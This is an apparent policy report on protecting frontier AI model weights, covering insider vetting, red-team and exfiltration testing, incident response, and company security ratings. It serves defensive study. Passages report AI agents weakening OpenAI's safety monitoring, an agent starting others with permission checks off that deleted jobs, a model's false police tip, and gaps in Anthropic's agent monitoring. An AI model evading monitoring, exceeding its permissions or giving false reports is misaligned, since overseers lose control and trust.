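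Many of the obligations depend on people telling the truth. Google already prohibited outside work related to its business and told employees to report remote work from abroad, but Ding followed neither rule. Such rules make it easier to discipline someone who breaks them, but a company also has to check compliance, for example by comparing declared travel with login locations.

People at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including people at SenL-4 and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The entrance requires more than a badge, so a colleague could not simply swipe in for someone else.

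This rule takes a lot of staff. Keeping two people in one room around the clock requires 336 hours of work a week, or nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Research offices are even harder to staff, because every terminal on the protected network has to be in a Red Zone. If 200 researchers at lower levels used those terminals and one escort could watch ten of them, the company would need 20 escorts at a time. Promoting most of the researchers to SenL-5 would reduce the need for escorts, but the highest level would no longer be a small group. A developer can reduce the staff needed by doing as much research as possible outside the protected network.

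### How an insider-threat programme works

An insider-threat programme combines information that different departments would otherwise hold separately. The draft's programme brings together information security, personnel security, physical security, legal staff and human resources. NIST's guidance, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint, calls for a senior official to run such a programme and a team from several departments to handle incidents. It also covers employee training and regular reviews of the programme.

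Human resources records matter because, according to NIST, repeated conflicts with colleagues or persistent signs of discontent precede some insider crimes. NIST also warns that using these records can raise serious privacy concerns, so lawyers have to help decide what the team may see. Most unhappy employees never steal anything, so the records are better for deciding where to look than for proving wrongdoing.

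Most of the warning signs in the two cases also have innocent explanations, as the table shows.

| Warning sign | Who would see it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to a personal account | Information security | The employee is saving personal notes |
| A badge swipe and a login in different countries | Physical and information security | A colleague used the badge to satisfy an attendance rule |
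| A resignation soon after unusual uploads | Human resources and information security | The employee is collecting examples of past work |
| Repeated visits to a restricted area | Physical security | The employee's desk is nearby |

Ding's badge swipes, uploads and resignation would have looked much more suspicious together than they did separately. He resigned less than three weeks after he was interviewed about the uploads, and a programme that linked the two events could have reopened the case before the tip arrived.

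When such signs reach a threshold, the draft requires protective action, including suspending access. It cites NIST control AC-2(13), under which an organisation disables high-risk people's accounts within a time limit that the organisation sets. The specific triggers are in the separate framework document. A developer that writes its own triggers could suspend access at once for an attempted copy of the weights, a recorder in a meeting room or a confirmed false statement about location. Weaker signs, such as one unusual upload, could lead to a review instead. A suspension should cover accounts, badges and devices together, because Ding still had a working laptop after Google cut off his network access.

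False alarms are unavoidable because thieves are rare. If three of a company's 3,000 employees are stealing from it, and its monitoring flags all three along with 1 per cent of everyone else, about 30 of the 33 people flagged will be innocent. With six million file transfers a day, even one false alarm per 100,000 produces 60 a day.

A fair process treats an alert as a reason to investigate, not as proof of wrongdoing. The team can suspend only the most sensitive access, continue to pay the employee and tell as few colleagues as possible. Someone who did not raise the alert should review the evidence before any dismissal, and the employee should have a chance to respond. If the suspicion is unfounded, the company restores access and keeps the alert from affecting the employee's career.

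Investigators also have to avoid closing real cases too early. Google's investigator could have searched the existing logs for Ding's other uploads before accepting his explanation. Such a search takes little effort and does not depend on the suspect's honesty.

### What private employers can't do

Private vetting has legal limits that government vetting doesn't. In the United States, an employer needs an applicant's written permission to buy a background report from an outside company, and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. Federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests. California generally voids agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so a developer based there can restrict former employees mainly to protect its secrets. Other countries have different rules, so a company with offices abroad has to check them before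 using the same questionnaire everywhere.

Employers also can't monitor suspects' private lives. The FBI used a search warrant to read Ding's personal accounts. In the OpenAI case, investigators allege that a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife contained questions about building and hiding recorders. A company would normally have no right to look at a spouse's account, however closely it monitored its own systems.

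Nationality is the hardest issue because AI developers recruit from a small worldwide pool. Federal law generally prohibits employers from rejecting people for their national origin and restricts discrimination by citizenship, with exceptions where a law or government contract requires it. NIST's guidance lists citizenship and nationality among the criteria an organisation may use to screen outside developers, but that does not exempt private companies from those laws.

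Foreign ties are also weak evidence, because many foreign-born engineers visit relatives and receive job offers from home. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors opposing bail for Alfozan cited his contacts with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI project. His lawyers said he had travelled to Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years and was close to becoming a US citizen. Prosecutors later said they knew of no evidence that he was a foreign agent.

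Suspecting people because of their origin has worked poorly before. Under its China Initiative, the US government prosecuted a series of academics of Chinese origin, mostly without success, and it ended the program in 2022 after criticism from rights groups. A developer that treats one nationality as suspect may also lose good researchers to competitors and make others reluctant to report foreign contacts. It is safer to base checks on the access a job requires and apply them to everyone in that job. The developer can also track whether its alerts fall disproportionately on one group.

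Close monitoring can discourage employees from sharing research or raising safety concerns. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, according to Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026). The researchers denied wrongdoing and warned that abrupt dismissals were damaging the company's open culture. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns or speaking out, and no report has linked them to the recording device in the article's title. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can reduce the risk of silencing employees by giving them a protected channel for reporting safety problems, outside the insider-threat team's control.

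### Whether staff need government clearances

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a company can vet its staff well enough to stop a top-priority state operation, and list this among their main open questions. A government can check border records and intelligence files that no employer can see. Lying on a clearance form is also a crime, while someone who lies to an employer may only lose a job. These advantages matter most against a recruit whom a foreign intelligence service has prepared, with a clean employment history and convincing referees.

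However, US clearances normally go only to citizens. Ding and Alfozan were both permanent residents, so a clearance requirement would have excluded them, but also every innocent colleague who was a permanent resident. Clearances also take time, and they let a government influence who can work at a private company. An official could remove a researcher from a project without the company's agreement by withdrawing their clearance.

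People with security clearances also become spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. A check of intelligence files might also have turned up nothing about Ding, since Judge Chhabria found no indication that his colleagues in China had government ties. Border records would have been more useful, as Ding spent almost five months in China from October 2022. But Google could have learned much the same from his login locations.

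Security clearances make the most sense for the few people who could copy the model weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits that group to 20, few enough that a developer could fill it with people able to get clearances. Requiring clearances for all researchers would exclude far more talented people and add little protection against ordinary theft. For everyone else, private vetting, limited access and good use of existing logs are a better use of resources, whatever help the state eventually offers.

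### AI agents as insiders

AI agents that write code or run experiments also have legitimate access. The SL5 draft treats models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct insider threat. The draft expects many defences against states to help, but this version contains no measures specifically for misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend). In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission to do so.

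Background checks and the threat of prison have no equivalent for an AI agent. A two-person rule provides little protection if two copies of the same model approve each other's actions, because both may make the same mistake. Until more specific measures exist, a developer can give each agent its own account and only the permissions its task needs, and require a human to approve any change to logs or monitoring. The monitoring system should run where the agents can't alter it, even if someone tells them to fix a problem there.

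## Testing the defences and responding to a breach

A developer that has restricted access, isolated its weights and vetted its staff can find out whether these measures would stop a thief only by attacking its own systems or paying someone else to do it. It also needs a plan for responding to a successful attack, a subject RAND left out of its 2024 report.

### Checking that a control exists and that it works

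Suppose a company promises to close departing employees' accounts on their last day. An auditor can read the policy and confirm that someone is responsible for it, or try to log in to the accounts of 20 people who left last month. Reading the policy is quicker and makes companies easier to compare, but the auditor has to try logging in to find out whether an attacker could use an old account.

*CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes two tests that show how much a checklist can miss. CISA attacked two critical infrastructure organisations at their request. Both had a security operations centre, a team that watches the network for intruders, so a checklist would have given both a tick for having one. At one organisation, CISA's testers took over several workstations, gained wider permissions and moved on to other systems without the centre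 noticing. At the other, the centre caught and isolated the first attempt. CISA then let its testers start from inside the network, and the centre still intercepted some of what they did.

Gekker and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to read documents and also test controls in practice. Otherwise, they warn, companies will improve their scores without improving their defences. They also want auditors to rotate and not to sell advice to the companies they audit. They call for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusions and whether companies that score well suffer fewer incidents.

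### The tests at each level

RAND adds tests as the levels rise. The table gives the main ones, with the level at which each first appears.

| Level | Test | What it can reveal | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own team looks for flaws at least once a year | Mistakes in settings and design | Flaws the team has overlooked in its own work |
| SL2 | Accredited outsiders try to break in before the company treats the system as secure | Routes open to ordinary professionals | Routes that need inside help, more time or unknown flaws |
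| SL3 | An elite red team attacks with access to design and code | Routes open to skilled criminals or an insider | Routes beyond the team's skill, budget or permission |
| SL3 | Specialists search for intruders already inside | A break-in that nobody noticed | Intruders with unfamiliar tools |
| SL3 | Staff plant decoy copies of the weights | Someone looking where nobody should | Thieves who know where the real file is |
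| SL4 | Software and people try to get data out of the protected area | Gaps in its isolation | Routes that nobody tried |
| SL5 | A dedicated team hunts for zero-days | Unknown flaws in software the company uses | Flaws that only an attacker has found |

The red team at SL3 gets much more help than a real outsider would. It receives the system's plans and code, employee logins for testing insider attacks, and any other access it needs to test other parts of the system. Without this help, testers can spend most of their time getting past the outer defences and never reach the inner ones. RAND also wants the team to include people with a record of finding and exploiting new flaws. At SL4, the team needs experience of dealing with foreign intelligence services, and it also tests the building's physical security.

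### Trying to steal a dummy copy

RAND describes two kinds of theft test for SL4. In the automated test, software inside the protected area continually tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. In the manual test, people start at the server that holds the weights and look for unusual ways to get information out. The automated test can run every day, so it can catch a cable or setting that someone changed the day before. People are better at finding routes that nobody has programmed the software to try.

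A developer can have testers try to steal a file of random data instead of the real weights, so that no harm is done if they succeed. They don't have to move the whole file. If a connection is limited to 150 kilobits per second, at most about 68 megabytes should get out in an hour. If a gigabyte does, the limit isn't working. Testers should also use several routes at once and send small batches from different accounts, as a careful thief would.

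As when testing the logs, the developer shouldn't warn the staff who monitor the network. It can then measure separately whether the data gets out and how long someone takes to react.

### Looking for intruders already inside

A penetration test shows whether someone could break in. To find out whether someone already has, specialists carry out a compromise assessment, searching machines and logs for unfamiliar programs, odd connections and unusual account activity. RAND calls for frequent compromise assessments at SL3 and continuous ones at SL4, on every device with access.

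A search that finds no intruder is weaker evidence that a network is clear when the intruder might be highly capable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder is inside and the search would detect 70 per cent of such intruders. Finding nothing lowers the chance to about 3 per cent. If the intruder would be a state with custom-built tools, and the search would detect only 10 per cent of such intruders, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or could only report finding no evidence of tampering. Proof requires a trusted record from before the intrusion, such as digital fingerprints of the files stored on a system the intruder could not reach.

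Decoys help to fill this gap because they don't depend on recognising the intruder's tools. But an untouched decoy is weak evidence of safety, especially from insiders who know which file is real. RAND therefore wants most employees not to know which decoys are in use.

### Why a clean result says little about a top state

Even for attackers no better than the red team, a few tests without a breach are weak evidence of security. If three equally skilled teams attack independently and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. To rule out a success rate above 10 per cent at the same confidence level, the developer would need 29 failures in a row.

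Few companies can pay for 29 elite red teams, but AI testers make repetition much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on AISI's simulated network was $168, so 29 runs at that price would cost less than $5,000. These runs would not count as 29 independent tests, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. AI testers could also do damage. US agencies advise using AI for red-teaming only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Running such tests on a replica of the network is safer than running them on the network itself.

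A top state also has far more resources than any hired team. Ten testers working for three months put in 2.5 person-years, while RAND's OC4 attacker can put in 100 and an OC5 operation with 1,000 people over three years can put in 3,000. A state can also threaten an employee's family or tamper with equipment before delivery, which a hired team cannot lawfully do.

Testers who lack a state's capabilities can partly make up for it by starting with what a state might obtain. A developer that can't hire someone with a secret zero-day in its firewall can give the red team access behind the firewall and see whether the next layer of defence stops them. This works only for capabilities that someone has thought to include.

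Clean test results also go out of date. AISI's hardened network withstood attacks only until newer OpenAI models arrived. A developer should repeat its tests when attackers' tools improve, even if its own systems haven't changed.

### Red-team specifications for each class of attacker

Gekker and colleagues report that companies can already buy red-teaming that matches OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though it is often expensive. No commercial service can fully simulate OC5. No common standard defines what an elite test must include, so a company can hire a small team, forbid the most promising attacks and still advertise a clean result.

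One proposal is to write specifications for each attacker class. These would set the testing team's expertise, size, budget and time, and list what it may do, including deceiving staff, running malicious software and entering buildings. For OC5, the team would start with insider logins, physical access and network access that stands in for a zero-day. The specifications would also set repair deadlines, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, and require a new test afterwards. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this idea second for cost-effectiveness among the field's priorities.

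Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers and governments. Two of the three co-founded the company and own part of it. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the paper's recommendations, including this one, and that the company's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings. One of the founders, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, which included elite red teams in SL3. RAND gave the independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias in the paper's methods and recommendations.

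The conflict of interest is a reason to give the ranking less weight, but it matters less for the underlying argument, since anyone can compare a hired team's resources with RAND's definition of OC5. Gekker and colleagues also recommend tests by government teams, which they say can be better than commercial tests because they draw on real intelligence. A developer can protect itself by having someone other than the red team's employer write the specification and by changing teams between tests.

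### Evidence for a claimed level

A developer that claims to have reached SL3 should be able to show an outside judge which systems and copies of the weights the testers covered, what the testers were allowed to do, which attack routes they found and whether those routes were still open when retested. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* adds that everyone should agree in advance what counts as success. One team may count an alert as a success, while another expects someone to investigate it and stop the attacker.

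With such a record, a claim about SL3 can be fairly convincing, because a good red team resembles the attackers that SL3 has to stop. The evidence for SL4 will be weaker. For SL5, the available tests can only show that a developer has failed. Anyone who rates developers from their published policies sees very little of this evidence.

### Preparing for a suspected theft

In May 2026, CISA learned from a reporter that some of its cloud keys were in a public code repository. It had no response plan for this type of leak and lost time writing one during the incident, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Replacing the keys also took longer than expected. The researcher who found them had sent nine emails without an answer. An AI developer also needs a clear channel for such warnings, because an outside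 tip exposed Linwei Ding at Google.

The plan should name the people who may take disruptive steps. FedScoop describes an exercise in which an analyst spots an attack but doesn't know who can approve disabling an account. Saul (2026), who leads an incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to draw up a decision tree beforehand, showing what they can isolate without breaking their services and what harm doing nothing could cause. The decision tree also guards against overreaction. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than they need to.

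General incident-response guidance is only a starting point. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guide and replaced the 2012 edition that RAND cited. NIST plans to adapt it for AI, possibly with one part on cyberattacks and another on misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Gekker and colleagues list model theft among the incidents that existing frameworks largely fail to cover, so for now a developer has to write the model-theft section of its playbook itself.

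### A worked example

Suppose a developer with a two-terabyte model has reached SL3 but hasn't yet installed a physical limit on outgoing data. Early one Saturday, a backup system's account opens a decoy copy of the weights.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 02:10 | An alert about the decoy reaches the duty analyst | Duty analyst |
| 02:20 | The analyst blocks all outgoing traffic from the storage network and suspends the account | Duty analyst, alone |
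| 02:45 | Staff copy the servers' memory and logs to a separate system | Incident lead |
| 04:30 | The logs reveal that the account sent out 260 gigabytes of encrypted data over 11 days | Incident lead, who declares a suspected theft |
| 06:00 | The company decides whether to keep serving the model | Chief executive, or the head of security if the chief executive can't be reached |
| 08:00 | The company calls law enforcement, its cloud provider and other developers | Chief lawyer |
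| Saturday and Sunday | Staff replace keys and passwords and search for other ways in | Head of security |
| Monday | Researchers report what a thief could do with the model | Chief executive and board |
| Day 12 | Outside testers repeat the attack, and the storage network reconnects if they fail | Head of security |

The analyst acts before knowing what happened because the account had been sending an average of 2.2 megabits per second, and at that rate each hour of delay could let out another gigabyte. Blocking the whole storage network also stops an intruder who has a second account. The analyst leaves the servers running, since switching them off would erase evidence in their memory.

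By 04:30, the team knows that the account sent out more than 200 gigabytes, but not what the data was. That is enough for a usable copy of a two-terabyte model. The key system's log also shows that on the second day the account requested the decryption key, without which the thief might have only an unreadable file. The incident lead should therefore assume that someone has a working copy until evidence shows otherwise.

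Stopping the public service at 06:00 would help if the intruder could still take data through it or had altered the model or its software, but it would not recover the copied weights. Here, the public servers use a separate network and separate accounts, and their software matches the protected reference copy. The chief executive therefore keeps them running but pauses fine-tuning, which depends on the storage network. If the team could not rule out an intruder on the public servers within a few hours, stopping them would be safer. The team also watches the service more closely, because someone with the weights can search privately for prompts that defeat its safeguards.

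RAND expects companies from SL2 upwards to report severe breaches to law enforcement, even suspected ones. The law may also set deadlines for reporting. The company should make the first calls by phone, in case the intruder can read its email. It should also tell any supplier whose systems the intruder may have used. Other developers need technical details they can act on, such as the addresses that received the stolen data.

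### When nobody can recall the copy

Replacing the encryption key after a theft protects only future copies, because the old key still opens the stolen file. The developer can't undo the theft, but can still reduce the harm it causes.

The harm a stolen copy of the model could do depends on the model's dangerous abilities, who took it and whether they have the chips to run it. A criminal might sell or publish the weights, and the developer may then find them online. A state would probably keep them secret, so months without a sign of the copy would not mean that the theft had failed.

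If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run its own copy on widely used programs and report what it finds to the programs' makers before the thief puts the model to use. It can also use this time to warn government agencies about the model's other worrying abilities. This work is most urgent in the first months, while the stolen model is still ahead of open ones.

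In this example, the decoy limited the loss but did not prevent it. A physical limit of 150 kilobits per second on outgoing data would have let out about 18 gigabytes in the same 11 days, less than a tenth of a usable copy. Developers can rehearse such an incident as a tabletop exercise, in which the people named in the plan talk through each decision under time pressure. The SANS Institute asks whether companies have practised handling two or more serious incidents in the same week.

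### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices deal with AI agents that take significant actions outside their instructions, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into other systems. NSA (2026) recommends them to all organisations that use AI.

The main definition therefore excludes theft by an outsider. It also excludes cases where an attacker uses a hidden instruction to trick an agent into copying weights, because the agencies count that as an instructed action. The guidance does apply if an agent copies the weights on its own initiative, and the agencies single out the copying of weights as a channel to restrict.

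Much of the advice would also help after a theft by a person. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend the following at each stage:

| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need; practise responses; have senior leaders accept the risk before a run starts |
| Detect | Monitor the model, its supporting software, the machine and the network; keep agents away from the monitors and logs |
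| Respond | Stop the agent and pause similar ones; withdraw its credentials; save the weights, checkpoints, logs and blocked actions |
| Recover | Rebuild from trusted copies; replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | Tell affected parties and the government; share lessons publicly where appropriate |

Two recommendations are specific to AI. Investigators should check important facts with people and with models from a different family, because a related model may share the fault or repeat a false account. If the incident happened during training, the developer should make sure its repairs don't teach the model to hide such behaviour.

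According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not contain an AI agent, because the agent may have access to many connected services. They also noted that AI systems can respond differently to similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Investigators therefore depend on records made at the time.

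TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, criticises the guidance for neglecting the organisations that agents break into. It also says the monitoring advice leaves out the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act. Mitiga may benefit from demand for such monitoring, but the delays the article lists are concerning. One Anthropic model's false tip to the police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach. Neither incident involved stolen weights, but if a theft of weights went unnoticed for 72 days, even a connection limited to 150 kilobits per second could leak 117 gigabytes, more than half of a usable copy in the example.

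### Sharing warnings between developers

An attacker who breaks into one AI company may use the same method on the next, so a quick warning can protect the others. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, runs a private channel for such warnings. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress in June that all six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had joined the Forum's voluntary information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities that are specific to the most advanced models.

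The arrangement is voluntary, so a member that has lost its weights can say nothing. Mistral, which had a model leak in 2024, is not a member. Meserole, who directs the Forum, also said that companies need clearer rules on what they can share under competition and export-control law, and on when the government might have to publish what they tell it.

Gekker and colleagues think the Forum includes too few companies and shares too little security information in a structured way. They favour a larger, dedicated organisation like those in finance and energy, with protected reporting, joint response plans and links to government. Meserole argues that strengthening existing channels is faster than building new institutions. He has an interest in the Forum's role, but he is probably right about speed, since its members have already agreed terms and begun to work together. A dedicated organisation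 would be more useful to companies outside the Forum. A developer can't rely on either to warn it in time, so before an incident it should also exchange emergency contacts with its main competitors, cloud providers and law enforcement.

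## How AI developers use the playbooks and how far they have got

Frontier developers have published frameworks that give stronger protection to models with more dangerous capabilities. They publish far less about how well that protection works. Outsiders have to judge it from the companies' own risk reports and announcements and, since December 2026, from a rating of OpenAI and Anthropic that unnamed people described to the Financial Times.

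### What triggers stronger security

Under these frameworks, a developer tests each new model for dangerous capabilities. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place before release or, for the most serious thresholds, during development.

Anthropic calls its standards AI Safety Levels (ASL). The current one, ASL-3, applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons, according to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the attackers ASL-3 covers, and the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises it. The table compares ASL-3 with the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

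| Framework | What triggers stronger security | Attackers in scope | Attackers excluded | RAND's levels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2026) | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Criminal groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states with new chains of zero-days | No, its own scale |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement; "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too | Describes areas of control, such as access management, instead of attacker classes | No classes listed | No, its own standards |
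| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Help with weapons or cyberattacks (SL2); substantially faster AI research (SL3); fully automated AI research (SL4) | RAND's classes up to the level required | Even at SL4, top-priority operations by the most capable states | Yes |

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, while ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

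The frameworks also disagree about how much security the most dangerous capability requires. For a model that can fully automate AI research, Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL4, while the SL5 Task Force wrote its draft standard with such a model in mind. Anthropic's roadmap doesn't name a security level, but it lists projects to complete by the time such a model exists, including a mock secure research environment. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

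### Promises that changed in 2025 and 2026

All three companies have kept the option of doing less if their rivals do less. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field and says that whether it adopts them may depend on what other developers do.

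In February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, includes this change among his complaints, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before it first applied ASL-3, so that the standard no longer had to protect against insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

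One argument for making such promises conditional on rivals' behaviour is that guarding one company's model doesn't make the world much safer if a rival loses an equally dangerous one. But a company that can lower its standard because of a rival has less reason to prepare for the higher one, and outsiders can't rely on the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it.

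Other changes strengthened security. In spring 2025, Anthropic announced clearance levels for employees, separate permissions for each role and regular sweeps of its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*. A similar sweep found the recorder at OpenAI 18 months later.

Anthropic's roadmap now also sets public goals with target dates. In May 2026, the company postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security projects from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more basic improvements. On 19 October, it said it had broadly achieved the main parts, and it added goals for the physical security of data centres. The public version of the roadmap leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees can read the full version.

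### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper got the rating from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. The rating does not cover Google DeepMind.

The accounts of the report in Daily Sabah, Free Press Journal (2026) and Protothema don't identify the assessors or explain their method. It is unclear whether the assessors compared the companies with RAND's 2024 benchmark, RAND's 262 controls from 2026, or the underlying goal of stopping criminals and insiders. They may have attacked the systems or only read documents and interviewed staff. If the assessment dates from early 2026, it would miss much of the work the companies have done since. "At or just below" could also mean that one company had reached the level and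 the other hadn't.

One named expert, Brianna Rosen, supports the lower reading. Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level she called well below what a company needs against a state such as China. It is unclear from the published accounts whether she took part in the assessments or saw them.

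Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed attackers would require more investment, and that protecting the strongest models is a matter of national security that requires companies and governments to work together. Its spokesperson also cited a delay in training its next model, the transfer of dozens of employees to security work and strict limits on the computers used for development, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, Protothema reports. In the replies these outlets reported, neither company disputed the rating or gave a different one.

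The rating measures vulnerability to theft, and ynet notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills, yet OpenAI's reported level of protection is, at best, the one RAND designed to stop criminals.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its own gaps

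Anthropic had already acknowledged much of this in the August risk report, which said that neither its own security nor any other frontier developer's was sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states with new chains of zero-days. The claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems as it can its own. Its assessment of its own security fits the December rating well, since SL3 includes insiders.

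Anthropic lists ten controls that protect the weights. Five of them closely resemble measures in RAND's benchmarks or the SL5 draft: limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, lists of approved software, hardware security keys and central monitoring. The other five restrict which devices can connect, where people can store data and which locations can issue privileged commands. They also divide the network into separate parts and make privileged cloud users log in again every hour.

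The list shows that Anthropic is using the kinds of measures the playbooks describe, but not how completely it applies them. The company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without making public which six, so readers can't tell, for example, whether the limit on outgoing data covers every copy of the weights.

The report is more specific about gaps in the monitoring of AI agents. Anthropic checked all internal agent activity of some kinds, but only 0.2 per cent of one broad category of requests in which models use tools. If an agent made 100 harmful requests in that category and the system sampled each one independently, it would have about an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one. According to thezvi, a second filter cut false alarms about 185-fold but, in two cases, also discarded most of the genuine alarms. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks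 attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

In one incident, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, one of which deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs were gone, and copying a file would have left no such visible damage. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

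According to the risk report, the contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April had obtained a key that gave them access for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the key within 90 minutes of finding out, so nearly all of that time passed before the company knew of the problem.

Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent because it is adding computing sites at providers whose security varies, and because attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. Stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison, so a developer that closes other ways of copying its model also has to protect its weights better.

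### A year of catching up at Anthropic

Much of Anthropic's security work in 2026 consisted of basic measures from the playbooks. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme that began in early April, after the security team concluded that Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. It also expanded its monitoring of individual machines and, by the end of August, was monitoring most of the internal agent use that had previously been unmonitored.

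RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 included several of these measures. Anthropic still had to make such changes in spring 2026, which is further evidence that a rating near SL3 was realistic and that the company had not been far above it.

Anthropic's roadmap aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of key improvements by 1 July 2027, months after the company thinks automated research could arrive. So the work is taking longer than the six to 12 months RAND allows for its SL3 controls, although Anthropic's list may go beyond SL3.

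On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its methods. It is also using Claude to help replace outside software with its own. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and that this was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

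The 18,000 fixes are hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. If most were minor mistakes in settings, they may have mattered less than one flaw in the system that controls access to the weights. Still, the number of fixes suggests that AI can speed up defensive work, which would lower the cost of reaching any level.

### How the SL5 Task Force works

The SL5 Task Force tries to prepare companies for the highest security level before they have to adopt it. It has about 50 people in two groups, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts it. One is an executive group of decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and government, who look for obstacles and ways to remove them. The other is a technical group, which includes security engineers from the developers and works on machines,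 networks, software, supply chains and personnel.

The participants define the threat, compare today's best security with what SL5 would require, and then build prototypes to fill the gaps. Besides the draft standard, the Task Force plans a roadmap, prototypes for whole computing clusters, and proposals for joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency.

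Engineers from the developers can say which rules would make training impossible and which would only be inconvenient, but they have the same conflict of interest as the company staff RAND interviewed. Taking part does not commit a company to adopting the standard.

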